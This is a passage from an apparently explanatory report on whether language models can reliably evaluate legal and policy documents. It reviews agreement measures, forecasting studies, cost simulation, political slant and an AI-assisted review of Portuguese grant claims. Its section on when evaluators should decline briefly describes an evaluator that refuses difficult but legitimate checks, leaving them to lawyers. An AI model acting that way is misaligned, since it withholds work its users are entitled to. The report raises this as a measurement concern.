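Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is very common. Suppose lawyers mark five of 100 clauses as faulty. Evaluator A marks every clause as sound, while evaluator B catches four of the five faults and wrongly marks four sound clauses as faulty. Both agree with the lawyers on 95 clauses, even though A finds none of the faults.

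| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and lawyers call the clause sound | 95 | 91 |
| Only the evaluator calls it faulty | 0 | 4 |
| Only the lawyers call it faulty | 5 | 1 |
| Evaluator and lawyers call it faulty | 0 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

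κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In Cohen's kappa, p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Evaluator B calls 92% of clauses sound and the lawyers call 95% sound, so p_e is 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878) = 0.59. Evaluator A finds no unsound clauses, so p_e is 0.95 and kappa is zero, which is a fair score.

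Kappa has a weakness of its own, known as the prevalence paradox. When nearly every item gets the same label, a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero even though the raters agree on everything else. Gwet's AC1 avoids this by using a different estimate of chance. With two labels it is

p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of items that the two raters call faulty. This number is small when faults are rare, so AC1 stays near the raw agreement. In the table, it gives the useless evaluator a slightly higher score than the useful one. A vendor that reports only AC1 on a set of mostly sound clauses has therefore shown very little, and a buyer should ask for the four counts.

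One of the more encouraging results on legal text comes from *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), which had language models write legal propositions from 50 paragraphs of decisions by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A legal proposition is a general statement of what the law is, for example that one EU state must normally recognise and carry out a sentence that another has forwarded to it. A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law graded 100 of the propositions, using a rubric that the researchers had developed with legal experts. The graders first checked that each proposition had its required parts, then rated qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source from 1 to 3, and finally gave an overall score.

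Three open models applied the same rubric. OLMo 3 and Saul, each with 7 billion parameters, gave every proposition the top score. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, reached an AC1 of 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, close to the 0.94 between the two experts. Its agreement fell to 0.85 when the researchers asked only for the overall score, without the earlier steps. Working through the rubric therefore seems worthwhile, at least for this model.

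The high AC1 values should be read with some caution because the experts also gave many top scores. They rated fidelity at 2.95 out of 3 on average, so a model that always gave 3 would have matched them about 95% of the time. Overall scores varied more, with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.60. These figures imply that a little over half were top scores, so agreement of 0.91 on that scale would be impressive. Xu and colleagues do not specify which ratings the coefficient covers.

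The experts also gave propositions from well-established cases a higher average overall score (2.66) than those from recent cases (2.35), while GPT-OSS scored the two groups about the same. New bills are more like the recent cases, which commentators have had little time to discuss. GPT-OSS had written half of the propositions it graded, so it may have favored its own writing. A test using only other authors' text would rule this out.

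### How good is the human baseline?

Agreement with experts varies a lot between tasks, even within one project. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two reviewers who classified ten reports of harm involving AI. The reports are not policy texts, but some of the categories come from law, including the EU AI Act's risk levels.

For ordered categories the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. If O_ij is the share of items that one rater puts in category i and the other in category j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance, then

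κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij.

A disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between ratings of 2 and 3. The two reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Without any change to the prompt, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, causes and the broad type of risk. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

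Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' explanations for their errors and proposed five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every classification. The researchers tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents that had led to the changes, so they plan to test it on others.

A model could also beat this baseline and still be less accurate than either reviewer. The baseline measures agreement between the two reviewers' first judgments, while a model's score measures its agreement with the answer the reviewers settled on after discussion. Each reviewer helped form that answer, so their first judgment was probably closer to it than to the other reviewer's first judgment.

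### Stability across runs and models

The same project ran each model three times on each incident. Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 69% of the time. High stability is not enough by itself, since the two models that gave every legal proposition the top score were also highly stable.

Changing the model can have larger effects. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested this with a crosswalk, a comparison of two documents under a shared list of topics. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) paired the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including South Korea's AI law and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Five open models (Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Nemotron Nano 3) scored the similarity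 of each pair from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical) on 15 activities, such as testing models or sharing information about incidents.

All five models had the same prompts and settings, yet their results differed substantially. They disagreed especially about watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. They all worked from the same relevant passages, which ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted and sorted by activity. The results would probably have varied more if each model had extracted and sorted the passages itself.

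Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, which compared the British agenda with a 2023 US executive order and with the 2025 US AI Action Plan. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by an average of one to two points. Semitsu and colleagues contrast this with high agreement among the researchers, but the contrast is smaller in the published scores. Any two researchers differed by an average of 0.58 points on the executive order and 0.98 on the Action Plan. On the Action Plan, the best models may have been about as far from a given expert as the experts were from each other.

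The three researchers worked from the extracted passages and the system's own summaries and comparison. A summary that misrepresented a document could have misled them too. Their scores therefore test how the models turn a summary into a number. Checking the summaries themselves would require people who had read the original documents.

Semitsu and colleagues suggest combining several models or taking a majority vote. This would reduce the influence of any one model's tendencies, but it fails when most of the models share a fault. In LP-Eval, the two models that always gave top scores would have outvoted the one that distinguished good propositions from weaker ones. An office could instead send a clause to a lawyer when the models disagree.

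How much the models disagree depends partly on what they have to report. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) used three models to score instruction files for AI coding agents against five principles. The models agreed on which principles the files followed best and worst, but gave different amounts of credit for partial compliance. A different model may therefore rank the weaknesses in the same order but give different scores.

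### A thousand documents, checked on six

The largest project to use a language model on AI policies is by MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then classified more than 950 documents from the AGORA collection by the risks, sectors and other topics they cover. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the project had covered more than 1,000 documents by April 2026.

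In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a language model scores each document on its coverage of each of 24 risks, giving a 1 for no coverage, a 2 for a brief mention and a 3 for a detailed account of what people must do about the risk. Early results put "governance failure" among the most covered risks. The *AI Governance Map* now warns against using this result because the model had not understood the category well enough.

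*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric, under which a document that sets up a supervisory board covers governance failure only if it also explains how such a board might fail. Nearly every AI law sets up some form of governance, so a model that overlooks this distinction will find the risk almost everywhere. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports the same bias more generally, with the model tending to find coverage wherever a text uses the language of governance. The researchers advise readers to treat the scores as broad patterns.

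Such errors affect later research. Hung and colleagues used the classifications to study 684 US federal documents and still list governance among the risks that get more attention. They also find that most documents mentioning a risk or sector give it no more than a few sentences. That finding may well be true, but a model prone to false positives would probably give a 2 to many documents that don't mention the risk or sector, which would exaggerate the pattern.

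Six documents were enough to choose a model but too few to show how well it would perform on a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative corrects misclassifications through spot checks and is running a systematic validation study. Until that study is complete, the map is most useful for finding documents for a person to read.

### When the evaluator should decline

The enforcement check on the insulation bill had separate answers for "absent" and "cannot tell", but some scales don't make this distinction. In the crosswalk by Semitsu and colleagues, a 0 may mean either that two documents differ or that one of them doesn't cover the subject.

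Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. *All evaluations*, by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, includes a general-knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's questions without a correct answer where the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

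A model that answers more questions correctly can still be the riskier choice if it also gives more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 59% of the other 30 wrong (about 18), and declines the rest. Another answers only 60 correctly but gets 4% of the other 40 wrong (about two) and declines the rest. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalize declining, so the second model scores higher, 58 to 52.

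These rates do not carry over directly to policy work. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, while an evaluator should be given the relevant documents. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still make up a reason why a clause is faulty. RAND's "unsupported" category is closer to the task, because the correct answer there is that the source does not support the claim.

An office can test its own evaluator by removing evidence. It could take 50 bills that the evaluator has checked correctly, delete the annex or definition that settled each check, and count how often the answer changes to "cannot tell". It should also count unnecessary refusals on complete bills, because an evaluator that declines every difficult check will have a low error rate but leave those checks to the lawyers.

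### Which tasks reach expert level

The evidence supports different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Expert level? | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grading legal propositions with a rubric | Close, for one of three models | Mostly good propositions, half of them by the model itself |
| Classifying incidents by cause or broad type of risk | Yes, for several models | Ten incidents and two reviewers |
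| Assigning an EU AI Act risk level | Only after changes to the prompt | The same ten incidents before and after |
| Scoring how similar two policies are | Not reliably | Two pairs of documents and no detailed rubric |
| Placing a claim in one of six truthfulness categories | Unknown | No measure of agreement between experts |
| Mapping the risks that a policy covers | Unknown | Full validation still unfinished |

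The PolicyLLM scorer's scores were also close to those of experts, but it had reference answers to compare with. The Harvard comparison of commercial models included no human scores.

A legislature could set its own baseline by having two lawyers label the same clauses independently, before either sees the evaluator's findings. It could then measure the evaluator's agreement with each lawyer in the same way as the lawyers' agreement with each other. The sample must contain enough faults. If 5% of clauses are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. An evaluator that catches four of the five has a measured recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. Old drafts that lawyers later corrected would supply many more faults for the same amount of reading, but the legislature would still need to test precision on ordinary drafts, where faults are rare.

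## Can an evaluator judge a policy's effects or its worth?

A policy's effects depend on facts that an evaluator can't learn from its text, such as how strictly officials will enforce it, how much money later budgets will provide and how people will respond. For example, the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates what bills will cost the state, reviewed a bill against AI models that encourage users to harm themselves or others. It wrote that the number of court cases is "difficult to estimate" and depends partly on how AI develops and how people use it.

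A policy's worth also depends on how much each person's interests count. Suppose an insulation grant costs taxpayers €1,500, adds €1,200 to the value of a landlord's property and saves the tenant €600. If every euro counts equally, the result is a net gain of €300. If the landlord's euros count half as much as anyone else's, the result is a net loss of €300. Both calculations use the same forecast, so no later measurement could show which weighting is right.

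### Predicting who gains and who loses

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict if an AI policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. Its data set, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 policies and 711 published analyses from law firms, think tanks and other outlets.

Whether a bill passed is the only outcome with an official record to check against. The researchers used 99 bills, 38 of which had passed, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on passed and failed bills. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. A model that read the bill's text scored lower, at 0.80, but adding a list of earlier events raised its score to 0.89. Some of that gain may be hindsight, because in a check of 50 policies, 229 of the events that the researchers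 kept came from analyses published after the bill's date.

Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model that PolicyLLM used, to assess benefits and harms. It identified which of 12 broad groups, such as model developers, were affected with an F1 of 0.62. Its average F1 for benefits and harms was 0.85, at least 0.17 higher than much larger prompted models achieved. Always giving the more common answer was right 62% of the time but had an average F1 of only 0.38, because it missed every case where the less common answer was correct.

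Le and colleagues warn that the analysts' assessments behind some labels "reflect documented judgment rather than measured welfare". The labels for the 12 groups mix researchers' coding with automatic labels in unknown proportions. In another test, on 34 narrower groups, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the labels from the published analyses. With labels like these, a model would be marked correct for predicting that the insulation bill benefits tenants if a law firm's article had predicted the same, even if no tenant's home became warmer.

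Fine-tuning may also teach a model the habits of whoever wrote the labels. On 260 hand-coded cases about named organisations, it raised the average F1 only from 0.61 to 0.69. When two annotators coded 90 such cases and could also answer "neutral" or "uncertain", they chose the same label for 72% of them.

The researchers also had models play the affected groups and talk to each other. This did not improve the predictions, though it looks more like a real policy debate. All three models tested predicted better when one prompt covered every group than when each group had its own simulated actor, and up to 20 rounds of discussion brought no consistent gain. In another test, actors adopted a partner's proposal in 35.5% of cases after reading the partner's full argument, and in 40.5% when the prompt only listed the action as an option. Without either, they took the action in 5.8% of cases. An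 official reading the transcript might therefore think the argument had persuaded the actors, when mentioning the option was enough.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Randomised experiments provide a firmer reference standard, because the control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised. The models, which had no web access, forecast effects first published after their knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them, from 21 papers.

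Vivalt measured the gap between forecast and reported effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison across outcomes such as income and school attendance. Astra's median error was about 0.053, compared with 0.082 for predicting each paper's results from the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

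An error of 0.053 standard deviations is small, but many policy effects are small too. If 20% of households are in energy poverty, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.1 percentage points. The insulation bill's sponsors predict a fall from 20% to 18%, so a typical error would be about as large as the predicted effect.

A range would give the committee more information than a single number. Vivalt asked the six models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of them gave ranges that contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict.

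These results may not carry over to legislation. Most of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's models drew from the plans had no clear match in the published results, and studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. A trial also recruits its participants and usually delivers the intervention as planned, while a grant programme has to attract applicants and keep its funding in the next budget. The original sample did include two studies of actual policies, on school phone bans and on limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same questions.

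Other studies did compare models with human forecasters. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those unpublished at its training cutoff, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. On 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested GPT-4 on one large experiment. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

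A model's forecasts can correlate highly with true effects and still be the wrong size. If three programmes have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is three times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Such a model could help a ministry choose which programme to pilot, but it would overstate the benefits of all of them.

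Simulated answers can also look realistic while the predicted effects are wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, roughly twice the regressions' error. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

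The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. A simulated household that approves of insulation may therefore be too likely to apply for a grant. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about a result from Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025). *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* reports that training on past experiments brought simulated answers in new studies 26% closer to real ones, which makes the answers more realistic but does not by itself show that the predicted effects improved.

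### Estimating costs with a simulation

Some costs are easier to estimate than other effects because they follow from a bill's rates and from data about households. A tax-benefit simulation applies the rules to each household in a survey and adds up the results. The non-profit PolicyEngine publishes free software that does this for the US and the UK. It estimates a reform's effects on the budget, poverty, inequality and individual households' incomes. A language model can extract the rates and thresholds from the bill, pass them to the simulation and explain the output.

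Suppose an amendment to the insulation bill pays the full €1,500 to households with incomes up to €20,000 and reduces the grant by 10 cents for every euro above that. The model has to extract three numbers: 1,500, 20,000 and 0.10. For a household with income y, the simulation then calculates

grant(y) = max(0, 1,500 − 0.10 × max(0, y − 20,000)).

It multiplies each grant by the number of real households that the survey household represents. A survey with only four households would give this result:

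| Income | Households represented | Grant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | 12,000 | €1,500 | €18.0 million |
| €22,000 | 10,000 | €1,300 | €13.0 million |
| €30,000 | 15,000 | €500 | €7.5 million |
| €40,000 | 20,000 | €0 | €0 |
| **Total** | | | **€38.5 million** |

The €45 million appropriation would cover this total, which assumes that every eligible household applies. If only 60% do, the cost is €23.1 million. The bill does not include an application rate, so the report should present the rate as an assumption.

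After an extraction error, the software would precisely calculate the effects of the wrong policy and give no warning. If the model misreads the reduction as 10% of the grant for every €1,000 of extra income, the grants in the second and third rows become €1,200 and zero, and the total falls to €30 million. A lawyer could catch the mistake by comparing the three extracted numbers and the formula with the clause, which takes much less time than checking the calculation for thousands of survey households.

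Rules that affect each other are harder to evaluate. If the grant counts as income for housing benefit, some households lose part of that benefit and the state recovers part of the grant's cost. *Testing multi-agent AI workflows for policy research* (PolicyEngine, 2025) describes a trial in which three AI agents fetched data, wrote the simulation scripts and drafted the report. The system handled the distribution of gains and losses better than it handled interactions between benefits.

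Language models working alone make many errors with tax and benefit rules. In mid-2025, the best models calculated fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns correctly on *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025). Newer models have improved, but in October 2026 the highest score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help with US food benefits, was 76.93%. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme) instead combines a language model with a solver that calculates the tax owed, because errors can be costly and an auditor must be able to trace the result.

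An office could measure how much a simulation helps by copying the design of *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026). It has five models calculate 14 quantities for the same 100 households, with and without PolicyEngine's software. The correct answers would need to come from an independent source. If they came from the same software, the test would measure only whether a model can operate it.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make a general case for this division of labour. They argue that a verbal description of data loses information that no model can recover, however large it is. If a question has m possible answers, and η bits of uncertainty remain after reading the description, then

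P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1).

For example, if a summary calls a programme's cost "modest" and leaves 1,025 amounts equally likely, η is about 10 and the bound is 9/10. Any model that has only the summary will be wrong about the amount at least 90% of the time. Vandeventer and colleagues add that decisions about money need repeatable results that people can trace to source records, with reliable measures of uncertainty. They would use the language model to translate questions and explain results, and a model built on the data to do the reasoning.

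The theorem is sound, but a bill states its rates exactly, so a language model that passes them to a simulation with household data avoids the loss the theorem describes. The argument is therefore a stronger case for using a simulation than for the new class of "large quantitative models" that the paper proposes. All three researchers are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio and develop such models. Their one deployed test was in network security, where a structured model chose how to respond to suspected intruders and a language model wrote the explanation. The structured model had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87, but these results are little evidence of how well such a model would estimate the cost of a benefit reform.

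Some analysts have language models estimate a policy's costs without running a simulation. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four language models to estimate that complying with the bill would cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that conventional estimates are "notoriously unreliable", then had chatbots play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. Without records from real firms, nobody can tell whether the chatbots' estimates are any better. Agreement between the models would not show that they are, because the models may have learned from the same articles.

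### Political slant in descriptions of policy

A model can influence how people judge a policy's worth by what it leaves out or how it words a summary, even if it gives no judgment itself. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash. The models had to report parties' positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, using passages the researchers supplied. In some tests, the researchers removed the relevant passage, made it vague or added a contradictory one.

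Open bias was rare in the German tests. The models scored 98% on impartiality, which covers praise, criticism and loaded language. Their overall score was 97% when the evidence was clear, but it fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when there was a contradiction. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that a passage was missing but often still answered from memory. Most of these answers matched the party's real position, but a party may change its position after a model's training ends.

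The drop varied by party. With the passage missing, Qwen's score for Die Linke, a left-wing party, was 28 percentage points below its score for the other parties. All three models also tended to soften political language, with large differences between parties. The far-right AfD was the strongest outlier, and its scores improved most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". The passages stayed the same, so the name alone appears to have affected the wording.

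The evidence on softening is less certain than the rest. Three other language models did the scoring, without human validation, and their scores agreed less on softening (an AC1 of 0.79) than on the other signs of partiality (0.97 or more). The researchers had also used a language model to standardise the parties' statements, which made them longer and more intense, so some of what counted as softening may have brought the text closer to what the party originally wrote.

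*Polistemics* tests how models describe positions, but assessing a bill gives a model more room for slant. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to questions of worth by having GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany, though no reference standard exists for the right allocation. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks do not adequately cover normative considerations and the plurality of values in policy analysis.

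A legislature can test whether a model treats bills differently depending on who sponsors them. It could submit the same bill several times under different sponsors' names and once with no name, then compare the findings and their wording. Since a model's answers may vary between runs, it should also submit the bill several times under the same name. If the results differ only when the name changes, the legislature would have a reason to remove sponsors' names before every check.

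### Should evaluators stop at verifiable properties?

Some would limit evaluators to checking what a reviewer can verify before the vote. A clerk with a calculator can catch a false report of a funding gap, but a wrong forecast may go unnoticed for years. *Polistemics* gives this view some support, because the models did worst when evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, and forecasts of new policies usually rest on such evidence.

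The opposing argument is that legislatures already rely on forecasts, and that people's forecasts are poor too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied 53,298 forecasts of research results from a public platform, covering 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated effects. Expertise in a field did not make them more accurate, and the more confident ones tended to be less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists never consistently beat simple rules and often did worse. If an evaluator reports no forecast for the insulation bill, the committee still has the sponsors' figure of 10%. Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, a model's forecast only has to be better than a person's.

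That test may be harder than it sounds, because DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the average of many people's forecasts predicted the real effects quite well. A model should therefore have to beat both the combined forecast of several officials and a simple baseline, such as the average effect of similar programmes.

People who want to keep forecasts out of evaluators' reports would need evidence that forecasts do harm. For example, an experiment might show that committees make worse decisions when a report includes a labelled forecast, or an audit might find that a model's errors favour one party's bills. To support including forecasts, advocates would need predictions of real laws' effects that were recorded before the vote and later scored against an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

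*No Note Is an Island* (2026) applies this kind of design to rule changes on an online platform. Language models and 12 people familiar with Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking feature of the Chinese social network Weibo, answered the same 40 questions from the same material. A statistical model estimated what activity would have been without each change, and actual activity more than 20% above or below that estimate counted as an increase or a decrease. As a baseline, always answering "increase" would have been right for 16 of the 40 questions.

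The 40 questions cover only five rule changes, too few to settle the matter. If a model's forecast were closer to the outcome than the officials' for 60% of laws, a study would need about 190 laws to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. To reach that number, several legislatures would probably have to pool their records.

For now, the case for including a forecast is strongest when a proposal describes its plan in detail and resembles interventions that researchers have tested. The evaluator should give the forecast as a range and keep it separate from the verified findings. Even a perfect forecast of what landlords and tenants gain would not settle a policy's worth, because that also depends on how much each gain should count.

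## What happened when public bodies used models to check applications?

An official who checks a grant claim mostly confirms that it meets the scheme's existing rules, and does not have to forecast a policy's effects or judge its worth. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two EU-funded programmes in Portugal where reviewers used GPT-4o to help check claims. The researchers built both systems, and reviewers had used them for just over three months when the paper was written.

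### Home-energy claims in Portugal

The home-energy programme had €30 million to reimburse people for new windows, solar panels, insulation and similar work. It received about 80,000 claims, with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each claim.

GPT-4o reads the documents and extracts details such as the price and the buyer's name. The system compares these with what the applicant entered on the form. If they match, it marks the field "No Verification Needed". If they differ, for example because the form gives €1,323 and the invoice €1,254, it marks the field "Manual Check" and shows the reviewer both values. About 10% of the documents were in file types that the system could not read, and it flagged those for reviewers to check. Processing cost an average of €0.09 per claim, or roughly €7,200 for all 80,000, and took less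 than three weeks.

The system checks only the items on its list. In a made-up sample report from the paper, an invoice from 2018 passes because the scheme requires a date after 1 January 2015. The claim that the invoice supports dates from November 2015, but no item in the sample compares the two dates.

To measure accuracy, the researchers examined about 7,000 fields from 200 claims. Marques and colleagues give these results:

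| Result | Share of fields |
|---|---|
| Correct | 88% |
| Minor error that a reviewer would notice at once | 5% |
| Missed a real discrepancy | 0% |
| False alarm | 3% |
| Misread or could not read the document | 4% |

The paper uses "false positive" for a missed discrepancy and "false negative" for a false alarm, the reverse of the usage in earlier sections. Its "negligible false-positive rate" therefore means that the system rarely passed a field it should have flagged.

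The 0% is rounded, so the system may have missed up to 34 discrepancies in the sample. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 14,000 across all 80,000 claims. Recall is also unknown, because the paper does not report how many fields contained a real discrepancy. If 100 did and the system missed 20 of them, the misses would still round to 0% of all fields, but recall would be 80%.

The sample was also spread evenly across the types of work, while heating and cooling systems made up 48% of the programme's real claims and insulation 1.4%. Accuracy on the real mix of claims could be higher or lower than 88%.

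### How much time did reviewers save?

The average time to evaluate a claim fell by about 20%, which took more than two months off the whole evaluation. Marques and colleagues also describe this as a 20.1% increase in productivity, but if each claim takes 20.1% less time, a reviewer can finish 25% more claims in a day.

On the test sample, the researchers judged that reviewers could skip the manual check for about 76% of fields. The share was highest for general eligibility (84%) and lowest for details specific to one type of work (67%). If reviewers did skip 76% of the field checks and saved 20.1% of their time, these checks had previously taken only about a quarter of their time (20.1/76 = 26%). The researchers suggest that other tasks may take up the rest. Reviewers may also have kept checking fields that the system had passed. The 76% comes from the test, not from records of what reviewers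 did, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

The share of applicants who appealed also fell, from 25.8% to 20.4%. Requests for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per claim. Marques and colleagues take both changes as signs that reviewers made fewer mistakes and judged more consistently.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from other changes over the same months. Reviewers had more practice by the later period, and the claims they handled then may have been simpler. Applicants with recent decisions may have had less time to appeal. Appeals could also have fallen because fewer claims were rejected. If 60% of rejected applicants appeal and nobody else does, a fall in the rejection rate from 43% to 34% would produce the reported change in appeals even if decisions were no more accurate. The paper does not include rejection rates or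 the number of claims in each period.

The agency could have removed most of this doubt by randomly choosing which claims reviewers saw with the system's findings, then comparing the time taken and the share of appeals that succeeded in each group. A successful appeal is better evidence of a mistake than an appeal alone, which may only mean the applicant was disappointed.

Reviewers disagreed about how useful the system was. Those who helped develop it were enthusiastic. Among those who joined later, experienced reviewers often found it very useful and estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others struggled to use it or lost confidence after seeing errors, most of them minor mistakes or false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 3% per field, and the test covered about 35 fields per claim, so a reviewer would see roughly one false alarm in every claim. Marques and colleagues warn that reviewers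 who lose trust may stop using the system. The opposite danger is automation bias, where reviewers accept the system's output without checking it enough.

### Standardised or copied summaries?

The other Portuguese programme has €32 million for small and medium-sized companies that want to expand abroad. Applications run to more than 50 pages, and reviewers said summarising them was the biggest bottleneck. GPT-4o drafts the summary, looks for inconsistencies, sorts the planned activities and suggests scores with reasons. Reviewers estimated that this could speed up their work by as much as 30%, but the paper reports no measured time saving.

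Marques and colleagues compared the model's summaries with the reviewers' own. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 for 50 past applications, which reviewers had summarised without the tool, and 0.99 for 11 applications in the current round, when reviewers had the tool. Three measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the tool helps reviewers to standardise their evaluations.

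Reviewers who copied the model's text almost word for word would get the same scores. BLEU, one of the wording measures, counts shared runs of up to four words, and two people who summarise 50 pages independently would hardly ever score above 0.9. The reviewers almost certainly kept most of the model's sentences. That may be a sensible way to save time if they checked the sentences first, but we can't tell from the similarity scores whether they did.

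Suppose a 300-word draft gives a company's expected revenue as €1.55 million when the application says €1.05 million. A careful reviewer corrects the figure, which changes one word and about four of the 297 four-word runs. The similarity score stays near 0.99, compared with 1.00 when a reviewer pastes in the draft unread.

The agency could distinguish the two possibilities most directly by planting wrong figures in some drafts, counting how many reviewers correct them, and fixing any that remain before anyone makes a decision. Editing logs would show what reviewers changed and how long they had the application open. Other reviewers could summarise the same 11 applications without the tool. If the tool had only standardised the format, both sets of summaries should contain the same facts and support the same scores.

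One of the published samples shows why the model's output needs checking. It says a project adds clear value because "the expected gains exceed the investment", but it gives both as about €200,000, and the gain is in turnover, not profit. The researchers had removed the company's name and may have changed the figures too, so the model may not have made the mistake.

The same study includes a better test of the model's judgment, using 764 past applications that people had reviewed without AI. The model had to pick out the activities that qualified for funding and label each as marketing or organisational. Its labels matched the applicants' own 90% of the time and the reviewers' about 70% of the time. Reviewers also agreed with applicants about 70% of the time, so copying the applicants' labels would have matched the reviewers about as well as the model did.

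The results on eligibility were weaker. The model agreed with the eight reviewers on between 58% and 85% of activities, depending on the reviewer. The reviewers accepted between 64% and 100% of activities, and a rule that accepted everything would have agreed with each reviewer more often than the model did. For example, the reviewer with the most applications accepted 93% of activities but agreed with the model on only 76%. The model may have caught some ineligible activities that such a rule would miss. An agency would need the model's precision and recall on rejected activities to check this, but the paper does not report them.

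### Screening research proposals in India

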